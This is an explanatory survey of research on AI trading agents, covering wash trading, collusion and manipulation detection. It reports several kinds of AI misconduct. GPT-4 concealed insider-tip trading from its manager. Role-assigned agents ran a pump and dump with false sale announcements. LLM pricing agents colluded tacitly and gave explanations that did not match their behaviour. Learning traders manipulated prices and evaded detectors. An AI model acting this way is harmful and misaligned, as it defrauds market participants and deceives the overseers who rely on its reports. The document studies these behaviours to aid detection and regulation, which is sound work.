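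| Ratings don't matter at the end | If this were the last round, would you switch to low quality? | 100% |

These are poor measures of what the sellers were planning. The researchers asked about the start of the market in every round, including the last. When they asked about identities, they told every seller that it had earned many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not it had. Cutting prices isn't dishonest, and sellers couldn't do it because the platform set prices. Even the 100% figure is ambiguous, since selling low-quality goods is honest if the seller advertises them as low quality.

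Sellers actually changed identity 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller over ten rounds. The answers behind the 63.4% figure could still have been truthful, because many sellers may never have had the terrible reviews described in the question.

The reasoning that sellers wrote before each decision is better evidence, because the researchers could match it to what the seller then did. When sellers misdescribed products in the ratings-only market, they wrote more about deception in rounds 8 to 10 than in earlier rounds. This fits a plan to cheat near the end, when ratings matter less.

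But an agent's written reasoning can also mislead. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 received an insider tip while trading under pressure. It used the tip in most runs and usually did not admit this to its manager. In another experiment, agents could cite the rules and still place orders that broke them. Ren and colleagues therefore rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, and records from exchanges, brokers or blockchains as the strongest.

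### A pump and dump with assigned roles

A pump and dump is a scheme in which someone talks up an asset they own and then sells it to the people they have persuaded. *Your Agent Says Yes* describes one in a simulated crypto exchange with ten agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran the market eight times for 72 rounds each, with prices rising in four runs and falling in the other four. They gave every agent a role and told the "whale", a trader with $500,000, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small traders and plan an exit. The instructions included MOON as an example of a token.

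In the reconstructed run, the whale put about $15,000 into launching MOON and kept 35 million tokens. The promoter publicly predicted that the price would at least triple, while privately planning to sell in round 5. A small trader followed the promoter's advice and bought about $4,000 worth of MOON. In round 3, the whale and the promoter both announced that they had sold, although a gate had blocked their orders. The small trader then sold half its tokens, and its cash rose by about $4,100, slightly more than it had paid for all its tokens.

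The gate blocked the whale four more times in rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 it flagged the whale's next order but didn't block it, and the whale had no tokens left by the end of the round. Its cash rose by about $17,000, not much more than it had put in. The researchers don't claim that anyone lost money.

The agents attempted this scheme because their assigned roles included the plan, though they chose the wording, the timing and how often to try again. Every run used the same model and the same roles, so we can't tell how often agents without roles would do something similar. The researchers say they didn't test whether a model would invent the tactic unprompted. They also required each agent to make at least one financial request in every round, so no agent could just wait.

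In the four runs with a gate, the gate labelled 745 requests as possible wash trading and blocked 30 of them. These labels don't establish that agents spontaneously wash traded, because they came from another language model that saw only part of what was going on. The researchers warn that the labels don't measure how common misconduct was, and the only scheme they report reconstructing is the pump and dump.

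### Traders that learned from profit alone

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained a trader without giving it malicious instructions. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that increase its reward. The reward was the percentage change in the value of the trader's portfolio. The trader had one control for buying or selling shares and another for setting a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, but it had no information about what either control meant. Meta's language model Llama 3.2 then wrote a social media post in that mood. A second trader read the posts and bought or sold according to how positive they were.

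Byrd replayed real orders for eight shares and one fund from five trading days. He ran 180 trials in which the learning trader couldn't post and 180 in which it could. Its average profit was about 50% higher when it could post ($803 versus $533), and it was higher in seven of the nine assets. He concludes that the trader learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit. He later published a paper on this, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*.

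The evidence is weaker than the 50% figure suggests. Profits varied so much that, if we treat the trials as independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. A comparison matched by day might be more precise, but Byrd doesn't report one. He also measured profits in the same hour of trading that the program had trained on, and he doesn't show how the mood of its posts related to its trades. And he had connected the mood control to a trader that treated posts as true, so the program only had to learn to use a control he had provided.

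Learning traders have also manipulated markets in other simulations with similar rewards. Byrd's earlier work showed that a learning trader could discover that spoofing was the most profitable strategy without anyone intending it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof a simulated market and disguise this as market making. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reports that learning algorithms in his simulations manipulated prices for profit and colluded; the next section covers the collusion.

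The result closest to spontaneous wash trading comes from Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. They put a small neural network in a market with 20,000 simulated investors who tended to buy after prices rose. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the network and favoured versions with higher returns. The trained network went through 8 to 11 cycles in 2,000 trading days. In a typical cycle, it bought for about 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for about 38 days, and then gradually sold its holding. Its return averaged 37.7% over 20 test runs.

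Zhou and colleagues didn't directly reward the network for buying and selling at the same time, which is wash trading in form, but they programmed the market so that doing so would push the price up. The network also set its buying and selling rates separately, using a function that never reaches exactly zero, so some self-trading was unavoidable. When they removed wash trading's effect on the price without retraining the network, its average return rose from 36.7% to 39.7%. That difference is within the normal variation between runs, but it suggests that wash trading didn't make the strategy profitable.

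Language models did not choose the trades in either Byrd's study or Zhou and colleagues' study. A language model was probably trained on text about wash trading, including text that says it is often illegal. An agent built on one might therefore arrive at the strategy sooner than these programs would, or refuse to use it.

### Two fleets outside the laboratory

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two groups of agents that the public could use. In the first, users put ETH into 3,505 vaults, each managed by a copy of Qwen3-235B. The agents made about $20 million in trades of 12 memecoins on Base over 21 days in February and March 2026. The median vault lost about half of what it started with.

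The second group of 500 to 599 agents traded perpetuals (futures without an expiry date) on the exchange Hyperliquid over the summer. Most used pretend money at live prices, and they also lost money overall.

The paper doesn't report any test for self-dealing, wash trading or collusion, so the absence of reported cases isn't evidence that the agents behaved honestly. There are still reasons to expect little wash trading in the first group: each agent could only buy, sell or wait, each trade cost 2.3%, and the paper describes no reward for volume. Under the earlier model, faking trades would be profitable only if the reward was more than 2.3 cents per dollar traded. Wash trading was impossible in most of the second group because simulated orders never reached the exchange. Neither group shows what agents would do if an incentive programme paid them for activity.

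Someone could still search the first group's blockchain records for self-dealing, starting by checking who funded each vault. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, thanks 3,505 users, which matches the number of vaults but doesn't prove that each vault had a different owner.

Timing would be a poor guide to fake activity. All the agents ran the same model and watched the same 12 tokens, so their trades could look coordinated even if they weren't. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults bought the same token within an hour. Pairs of opposite trades would also be a poor guide, because 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods that included both buying and selling.

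The second group also shows why investigators should check an agent's statements and its user's instructions against its trades. Agents that stated how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close their position took positions as large as those of other agents. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't state the risk. Another agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. An investigator who looked only at the user's current instructions would misunderstand those trades.

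Agents may also be good targets for fake activity. Those in the second group saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded contracts. They chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. Barton and colleagues didn't test whether agents respond to the volume ranking in the same way, but if they do, someone could fake trades to attract other people's agents.

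### An experiment that pays for volume

Existing experiments usually reward profit. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), for example, tested fourteen language models and told each agent to maximise its own earnings. A direct test of wash trading would give one agent ten accounts in a simulated market with independent traders, tell it only to earn as much as possible, and pay it for volume in some runs. The instructions shouldn't mention wash trading or list the profits from it, and the agent should always be free to do nothing.

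Suppose trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded. Five versions of the experiment would answer different questions:

| Reward per dollar traded | Extra instruction | What the version would show |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | How often the agent trades with itself by accident |
| 0.05 cents | None | Whether it chases volume even at a loss |
| 1 cent | None | Whether it fakes volume when faking pays |
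| 1 cent | Don't trade between your own accounts | Whether it obeys a ban |
| 1 cent | Trade between your own accounts | Whether it is able to fake volume |

The version without a reward matters because Nandi and colleagues found that agents with legitimate tasks sometimes match their own orders. The version in which agents are told to fake volume tests whether those that otherwise never do it know how to use their accounts. Other versions could give the accounts to ten agents with one operator, or pay for completed sales instead of trades.

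The main measure should be the share of the agent's volume in the exchange's records that passes between its own accounts and leaves their combined position unchanged. People who haven't seen the trades could separately judge whether the agent's reasoning describes a plan to fake volume. Comparing their judgments with the records would show how often the reasoning reveals wash trading, and how often an agent describes a plan it never carries out.

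The experiment would need many more than five runs. If an agent never faked volume in five independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If it never did so in 100 runs, the upper limit would be about 3%. Each run should count as one observation, however many trades it contains, because trades in the same market affect one another. Any runs with wash trading would also give researchers examples of fake trades by AI agents with known ownership, as the Mt. Gox records did for earlier traders.

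## Collusion between agents with different owners

When one operator runs both sides of a fake trade, investigators can look for a common owner, a shared source of funds or money that returns to where it started. All of these signs may be missing when the agents belong to different people. Each agent can have its own wallet and instructions, and the two may never have exchanged a message. Investigators may have only the agents' behaviour as evidence, and the same behaviour can have several causes.

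### Three explanations for one price

Suppose two agents with different owners both sell translations for $2, although competition would normally bring the price down to $1.50.

One explanation is that the owners, or the agents themselves, explicitly agreed to charge $2, and there may be messages to prove it. But researchers have shown that AI agents can hide messages from the people monitoring them, so a message log with no sign of an agreement doesn't rule one out.

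In tacit collusion, each agent avoids cutting its price because it expects the other to retaliate, so the agents don't need to communicate. Each would gain customers by cutting its price to $1.90, but expects the other to respond with a price war that would cost more than the new customers are worth.

The agents might also charge the same price because they run on the same model and it gives them the same answer. Each would then charge $2 whatever the other did. In the March version of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) liken traders' reliance on similar models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier instead of directly.

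Agents can also become alike over time without contact. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of a successful agent's. When the market charged agents for the length of their answers, eight of ten runs ended with all 20 agents descended from a single founder. The agents had no memory and didn't know how the market paid them, so they couldn't have planned this.

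### When two agents keep a bargain

Agents with different owners can cheat each other, a problem the ten-agent ring doesn't have. Suppose a marketplace pays sellers a reward of 3% of their sales and charges them a 1% fee. In each round, each of two agents can buy $100 of market summaries it doesn't need from the other. The seller keeps $102 after the fee and the reward. The table shows what each agent gains or loses in a round.

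| | Agent 2 buys | Agent 2 doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 buys** | Each gains $2 | Agent 1 loses $100, agent 2 gains $102 |
| **Agent 1 doesn't buy** | Agent 1 gains $102, agent 2 loses $100 | Neither gains anything |

If they meet only once, both do better by not buying, so there is no fake trade. But suppose they expect to meet again, and each stops buying for good once the other misses a purchase. Let δ be the chance that the reward programme continues for another round. An agent that keeps to the arrangement expects to earn

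2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that cheats gets $102 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the arrangement is therefore at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 102, or δ ≥ 0.98. The agents need to expect the programme to last about 51 rounds on average. More generally, if each purchase costs p and each agent gains g per round, the condition is

δ ≥ p/(p + g)

Both agents have to meet this condition. If agent 1 puts the chance of another round at 99% and agent 2 puts it at 95%, agent 2 will cheat, and agent 1 shouldn't start colluding if it can foresee this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly finds that collusion on prices is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other.

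The agents can get round this by making smaller, more frequent trades. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the programme will end. With one $100 purchase a week, δ is 0.95 and the arrangement fails. If the agents split the week's trading into a hundred $1 purchases, the chance that the programme ends before the next purchase falls to about 0.05%, and an agent gains $1.02 by cheating. Software can easily make a hundred purchases a week, so it may be easier for agents than for people to farm rewards with a stranger.

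### Programs that learn to punish

Experiments on tacit collusion have mostly studied prices rather than fake sales. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two pricing programs in a simulated market where each product cost $1 to make. Competing firms would have charged about $1.47, and a monopolist's markup would have been about twice theirs.

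The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table estimating how profitable each of 15 prices would be after every possible pair of prices in the previous round. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the estimate with the result. Nobody programmed them to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

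The pricing programs learned to earn 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing firms. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, the other responded by cutting its price to about $1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases.

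Programs that ignored future profits or couldn't remember past prices learned to charge close to competitive prices. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high in the main experiment. But learning took an average of 850,000 rounds with typical settings, which is more than a year and a half at one price change a minute.

Dou and colleagues ran similar experiments with traders who know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. Each can profit by trading aggressively on this information, but large orders move the price and leave less profit for everyone, so the traders earn more together if they all hold back. Q-learning programs learned to hold back in two ways.

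In one form of collusion, which resembles Calvano and colleagues' price wars, trading programs learned to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones. A program couldn't see the other traders' orders, but it could see whether the last price had moved further than cautious trading would explain. If one program traded more aggressively than the others, the resulting price move led them all to trade aggressively. This worked only when there was little random trading to obscure the signal and many investors didn't react to news.

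In noisier markets, the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose a program tries a large order and loses money because random trades go against it. It stops placing large orders, so it never discovers that they are usually profitable. If the large order makes money by luck instead, the program keeps using it until the luck averages out, and may still abandon it later. The programs end up favoring cautious orders because their results vary less. They earn more than competing traders would, although none of them punishes the others.

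### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can collude without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set both firms' prices for 300 rounds in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't tell it that its competitor was also an AI model.

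The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One stressed profit again, while the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A company could therefore raise prices by changing a few innocent-looking words in the instructions.

The agents' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but this can't explain the opposite effects.

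The 2026 version reports similar results with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Other experiments have found different forms of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes firms run by language models that divided up a market by specialising in different products, without talking to one another.

Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal collusion. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in *Faithful yet Collusive*. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate, but its explanation of how it set prices didn't match what drove them. The model whose explanation matched best still charged more than the competitive price.

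### Forcing one agent to cheat

High prices don't prove that agents are colluding, because an agent may just be bad at setting prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives an extreme example. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, ignored its competitor completely and charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of what competing firms would.

In their October paper, Tran and Yu therefore test whether agents punish cheating. They copy a simulated market partway through a run, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10% for one round, for example from $1.81 to $1.63. Both markets then continue with the same random draws, so any lasting difference between them should come from the cut.

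If the other agent charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, and its response is 1. An honest competitor would also lower its price somewhat, because its best price depends on what the other firm charges, but its response would be between 0.29 and 0.44. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than an honest competitor's and the cut is unprofitable.

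They also test agents that can't collude, such as those that care only about the current round, and agents told to punish, to check that the method catches them. Finally, they change units, for example by multiplying all money amounts by ten. This shouldn't affect whether firms compete or collude, so an agent whose markup doesn't grow in proportion is probably following a fixed rule.

The table shows some of the results for pricing. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

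| Agents | Price index | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.73 | 1.30 | No | Punish |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes | Influenced by the currency unit |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear effect | Fixed markup |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes | Deterred, but doesn't punish |
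| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercut it | 1.16 | 1.00 | No | Punishes, in four of nine training runs |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 1.01 | No clear effect | Punishes |

The fourth and fifth rows best show why the test is useful. An agent trained against a rival that copied its last price learned not to undercut, because the rival would match any cut. But that rival never cut its price first, so the agent never learned how to respond to a cut. An agent trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to copy the rival's last price. When Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the second pair punished undercutting, a difference that prices and profits alone would not reveal.

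Even the second pair was easy to cheat, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Two of the four successful training runs passed only narrowly. None of the language models learned on its own to start the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting rival, because they almost never tried it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to do so in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much practice.

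Tran and Yu's trading game is a simpler version of Dou and colleagues' game. With two traders, a cartel would earn 12.5% more than competing traders, and the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain it whenever δ is above 0.529. A cartel is much easier to sustain here than in the reward-sharing example because a trader gains far less by cheating. But no language model punished cheating unless Tran and Yu told it to. Q-learning programs moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading, but they didn't react to cheating, even though cheating was profitable.

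This supports Dou and colleagues' account of the learning error. The evidence for their other mechanism, punishment for cheating, is weaker. When there was little random trading, the programs reacted to cheating, but not enough to make it unprofitable. But Dou and colleagues think that punishment depends on investors who ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market had none.

The results also complicate Fish and colleagues' findings. Their evidence for punishment included an agent's tendency to follow its competitor's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model told to consider only the current round, which gave it no reason to punish. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full, but only two of its eight runs settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. Those runs lasted 100 rounds instead of 300, which may explain some of the difference.

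Messages can also be misleading evidence of collusion. When Tran and Yu let traders based on Qwen3-8B send each other one message per round, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. But none threatened retaliation, and the traders didn't respond when one of them cheated.

### Could a regulator run this test?

A regulator can't copy a live market, so it would have to test agents in a replica. It wouldn't necessarily need every company's cooperation. If one company handed over its agent, the regulator could write a script to stand in for the competitor, have it cut its price, and watch how the agent responded. The computing cost is small; Tran and Yu spent $109 on all their GPT-5.2 runs and tests.

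Making the replica accurate enough is harder. GPT-5.2 stopped fully matching price cuts when Tran and Yu changed one sentence of its goal so that only the current round counted. When they added a reference price to the instructions of trained Qwen agents, most of the agents adopted that price. A regulator would therefore need the exact model version, instructions, notes and price history. A company could also give the regulator a better-behaved version than the one it uses.

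The test can also miss collusion. An agent might tolerate one small cut but punish repeated ones, so a regulator should try cuts of different sizes and lengths. Commercial models may also give different answers to identical requests. In one check without a forced cut, a model running on OpenAI's servers gave identical answers in two copies of a market only 23% to 45% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% for a model that Tran and Yu ran themselves. More runs can compensate for this variation.

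If a replica isn't possible, Tran and Yu suggest comparing price cuts across similar markets, which would be less precise. The forced test seems most practical for large companies that a regulator already supervises. It would be of little use against an anonymous wallet whose owner can't be forced to hand over the agent.

### What antitrust law covers

Even if an agent fails the test, its owner may not have broken antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, including in financial markets, so courts look for an agreement. Companies that keep their prices high only because they expect competitors to retaliate against a price cut generally don't violate section 1. EU law also covers looser "concerted practices", but a company may still adapt independently to what its competitors do.

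By this standard, agents whose owners don't know each other aren't conspiring if they trade alike because they use the same model. That could change if the owners chose the same supplier in order to coordinate.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Lawyers usually mean an agreement, while Calvano and colleagues mean a system of rewards and punishments that keeps prices high. Fish and colleagues use the word more broadly, whenever a learning algorithm produces prices above the competitive level without anyone designing it to.

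The legal and economic tests can give opposite results. The Qwen traders that proposed acting together left messages that a prosecutor could use, though they never enforced anything. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts without sending a message, which would be much harder to prosecute, and its owner might not know. GPT-4 said no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

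Companies can't count on blaming the model for collusion. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company doesn't have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. A duty to test pricing agents before using them would be easier to enforce than a ban on tacit collusion, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the agents or their owners intended.

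### Records of joint farming

Two operators who make fake sales to each other to earn a reward may be easier to prosecute than two who keep prices high without communicating. For example, if the agents trade a security, the wash-trading rules described earlier can apply to a trader who knows a matching order is coming, even without an agreement. But investigators still have to show that the sales were fake.

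Investigators could start with the order of purchases. In the reward-sharing example, each agent limits its risk by buying a little, waiting for the other to buy about the same amount, and then buying again. Methods for finding closed groups might pick out the pair, and a marketplace's full records would show whether their purchases alternate like this and whether the trading began when the marketplace announced the reward and stopped when the reward ended. A transfer between the owners soon after the payout would be stronger evidence, because the owners may need to even out their shares.

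Some agent marketplaces keep more detailed records. According to Mao and colleagues, in ACP the two agents sign their terms, and an evaluator agent checks the work before the seller is paid. Investigators could see whether two agents kept ordering the same work from each other, and whether the same evaluator always approved it. The signed terms could even record an agreement to collude, although careful colluders would describe an ordinary sale.

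Real business partners also buy from each other, so balanced trade isn't enough to show collusion. The most useful records may be of rounds in which one agent failed to buy, perhaps because its server was down. A customer that wants market summaries has no reason to stop ordering them when the seller misses a purchase, but a colluding agent probably would stop. A marketplace could test this by delaying one agent's purchases for a day and checking whether the other agent stops buying.

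## How detection rules hold up against adaptive traders and high volumes

A marketplace can delay one suspected colluder's purchases to see how its partner reacts, but it can't do this for every pair of agents. Most surveillance instead relies on rules that run automatically over every order. In November, Nandi and colleagues used their simulator, TradeGauntlet, to test such rules on AI agents and on traders that adapt to the rules.

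### Self-matches by honest agents

They ran 1,680 twelve-minute sessions, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with its more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model saw the order book, its own orders and trades, and why any orders had been rejected, and then placed new orders. In half of the sessions, its task was to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply. In the rest, it had to make a market while keeping its net position within 30 lots. The detector looked for self-matches and for three patterns typical of spoofing.

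Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. In market making, every alert was a self-match. Without a gate, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions, compared with 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku matched its own orders in only 3 of 240 sessions, so the reminder had little to prevent, but it still reduced the quantity that Haiku both bought and sold by about a fifth.

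The gates rejected any order that would trade against the account's own waiting order, which reduced self-matches to zero. They also limited order size and the number of prices at which an agent could quote. The stricter gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the quantity it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Of the 89 orders this gate rejected, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices and only 16 would have been self-matches. A gate that blocked only self-matches might therefore reduce two-sided fills by much less, though the study didn't test one.

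Other limits can reduce trading even more. In hour-long sessions, a gate that also rejected new orders from a trader who had cancelled too many earlier ones cut a scripted market maker's volume by 75%.

### Why zero alerts prove little

A self-match detector that checks only completed trades will find nothing if a gate has already blocked the self-matches. Sonnet's completed trades included no self-matches, but its 16 rejected orders show that it was still making the mistake of placing orders that would match its own. An investigator who saw only the completed trades couldn't distinguish Sonnet from an agent that never tried to trade with itself.

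Limits on quantity have the same problem. If a gate caps an account's waiting orders at twice the market's usual depth, a detector that alerts at three times the usual depth can never trigger. Nandi and colleagues prove this for one of their own rules. An operator could report months without an alert from such a detector and still have learned nothing about the agent.

Exchanges should therefore keep records of rejected orders as well as trades. The number of rejected orders may differ from the number of self-matches Sonnet would have made without a gate, because Sonnet could read the reason for each rejection and respond to it.

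The simulator tested one account at a time, so the results also don't cover operators with several accounts. If agent 1 and agent 2 have separate accounts, a gate that checks each account alone will let them keep trading with each other.

### Patterns that the fixed rules missed

Nandi and colleagues then searched automatically for order patterns that could let a trader benefit from moving the price without triggering an alert. The patterns were forms of spoofing, not wash trading. They ran 24 searches under different gates and market assumptions, and tested each selected pattern in 100 new sessions. The fixed rules flagged none of the 2,400 sessions.

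The patterns generally lost money, because trading costs exceeded the gains from moving the price. They also depended on the simulator's calm prices. When the researchers replayed three patterns, all found without a gate, on real share price movements from 2012, each triggered alerts in more than half of the test periods. A new search on the real prices reduced this to about one period in ten.

A learned detector, a simple statistical model trained on examples of honest and manipulative sessions, did much better than the fixed rules. It flagged all 2,400 manipulative sessions and none of the 400 sessions by four honest traders. But it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by another honest trader, a large market maker that often replaced its quotes. Combining all the detectors caught no more manipulation and raised the market maker's false alarm rate from 15% to 23%.

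The detector got a perfect score, but its training examples came from the same family of patterns as the test, so a manipulator with a different approach might get past it. The same team also wrote the strategies, the honest traders and the detectors.

The researchers asked Sonnet to replace the search program, but it refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. They used only one prompt, so other models or wordings might give different results. The refusals also offer limited protection, since the search program had already found the patterns without a language model.

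### When most alerts are wrong

Most sessions in a real market are presumably honest, so even a false alarm rate far below 15% can make most alerts wrong. Suppose a marketplace checks one million sessions, 1% of them fake, with a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest sessions. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake sessions and 19,800 of the 990,000 honest ones, so only 32% of its alerts are right.

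In general, if a share π of sessions are fake, the detector catches a share d of them, and its false alarm rate is f, the share of alerts that are right is

πd/(πd + (1 − π)f)

| Share of sessions that are fake | False alarm rate | Fake sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1% | 15% | 9,500 | 148,500 | 6% |
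| 0.1% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

Catching more fakes hardly improves the share of alerts that are correct. If the detector in the second row caught every fake session, that share would only rise from 32% to 34%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise argues that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits the performance of software that looks for computer break-ins.

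The false alarm rate for a whole market depends on who trades there. The learned detector's rate was 3% across all five honest traders in the simulator, but it would approach 15% in a market where most honest traders were agents that behaved like the large market maker.

Published results can hide this problem, because researchers often test detectors on data with far more misconduct than a real market. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a detector whose alerts are right half the time, compared with less than one in twenty for the rule-based systems firms now use. But 20% of the accounts in its synthetic data are suspicious. The detector catches 60% of them and has a false alarm rate of 15%, so if only 1% of accounts were suspicious, about 4% of its alerts would be right, which is no better than the rule-based systems. The paper also says that its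 alerts would be less accurate in practice.

A stricter threshold can avoid most false alarms, but only by missing most of the misconduct. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares two detectors on about 1.4 million transactions, of which roughly 1,700 involved laundering. Fixed rules caught 525 of the laundering transactions and raised about 152,000 false alerts. A learned model caught 64 and raised eight false alerts. A marketplace that wants to ban accounts automatically might prefer the learned model, while one that only wants to choose accounts for closer review could use a detector between the two.

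Reviewing the 29,300 alerts in the second row of the table would take nearly 4,900 hours at ten minutes each. FINRA fined one broker, Velocity Clearing, $1 million over its handling of such alerts. Nicholson's *FINRA Fines Velocity Clearing $1 Million for Lapses in Manipulative-Trading Surveillance* reports that the firm's system raised nearly 150,000 alerts between December 2019 and June 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* reports that the replacement system raised about 15.2 million, of which more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025. These alerts covered wash trading, among other things, but the totals don't show how many were correct.

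A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose investigators check whether the money returned to the payer in each of the 29,300 flagged sessions. If this check confirms 90% of the fake sessions and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest ones, 8,550 fake and 990 honest sessions remain, and about 90% of the alerts are correct. Fewer would be correct if the same honest agents tended to fail both tests.

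If each session carries an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a busy honest agent has an 87% chance of at least one over 100 sessions. This calculation may be too pessimistic for a detector that scores whole accounts. *TRACK* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, tested what happens as ordinary activity is added to an honest account's record. Methods that pick out the most suspicious evidence kept a low false alarm rate, while methods that average all the evidence were more sensitive to the amount of activity.

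### The price of evasion

A detector can be useful even if manipulators can evade it, as long as evading it makes their manipulation less effective. Wang and Wellman studied this in *Market Manipulation* (2020), using a simulated spoofer that tried to move the price and a detector meant to distinguish the spoofer from an honest market maker.

The researchers trained a neural network to rewrite the spoofer's orders to look like the market maker's. They penalised large changes during training to preserve the orders' effect on the price. They then retrained the detector on the rewritten orders and repeated the process twice more.

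| Orders | Effect on price, compared with original | Average payoff | Caught by previous detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 100% | 411 | n/a | 100% |
| First rewrite | 50% | 362 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second rewrite | 30% | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third rewrite | 22% | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| Same purchases and sales without spoofing | 0% | 324 | n/a | n/a |

Each rewrite evaded the existing detector almost completely. But by the second rewrite, the spoofer earned no more than it would have by making its genuine trades without the deceptive orders. Spoofing works by making supply or demand look lopsided, whereas a market maker's orders are roughly balanced, so it is hard to imitate one and still move the price. Wang and Wellman caution that a cleverer adaptation might keep more of the effect on the price.

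This encouraging result may not apply to wash trading for a volume reward. A wash trade of 0.137 bitcoin adds as much volume as an honest trade of the same size, so an operator can copy honest trade sizes and timing without losing any of the reward. A detector is more useful if evading it forces the operator to give something up, such as money to an independent seller. Even then, the loss has to be large enough to deter the operator. On Polymarket, trading enough with outsiders to escape the network method could cost less than $30 per million shares.

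More recent work suggests that manipulators could automate how they adapt to detection rules. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) shows that a program can learn manipulation strategies from trading experience, without a model of how its orders move the price. An operator could give such a program feedback from a marketplace's enforcement.

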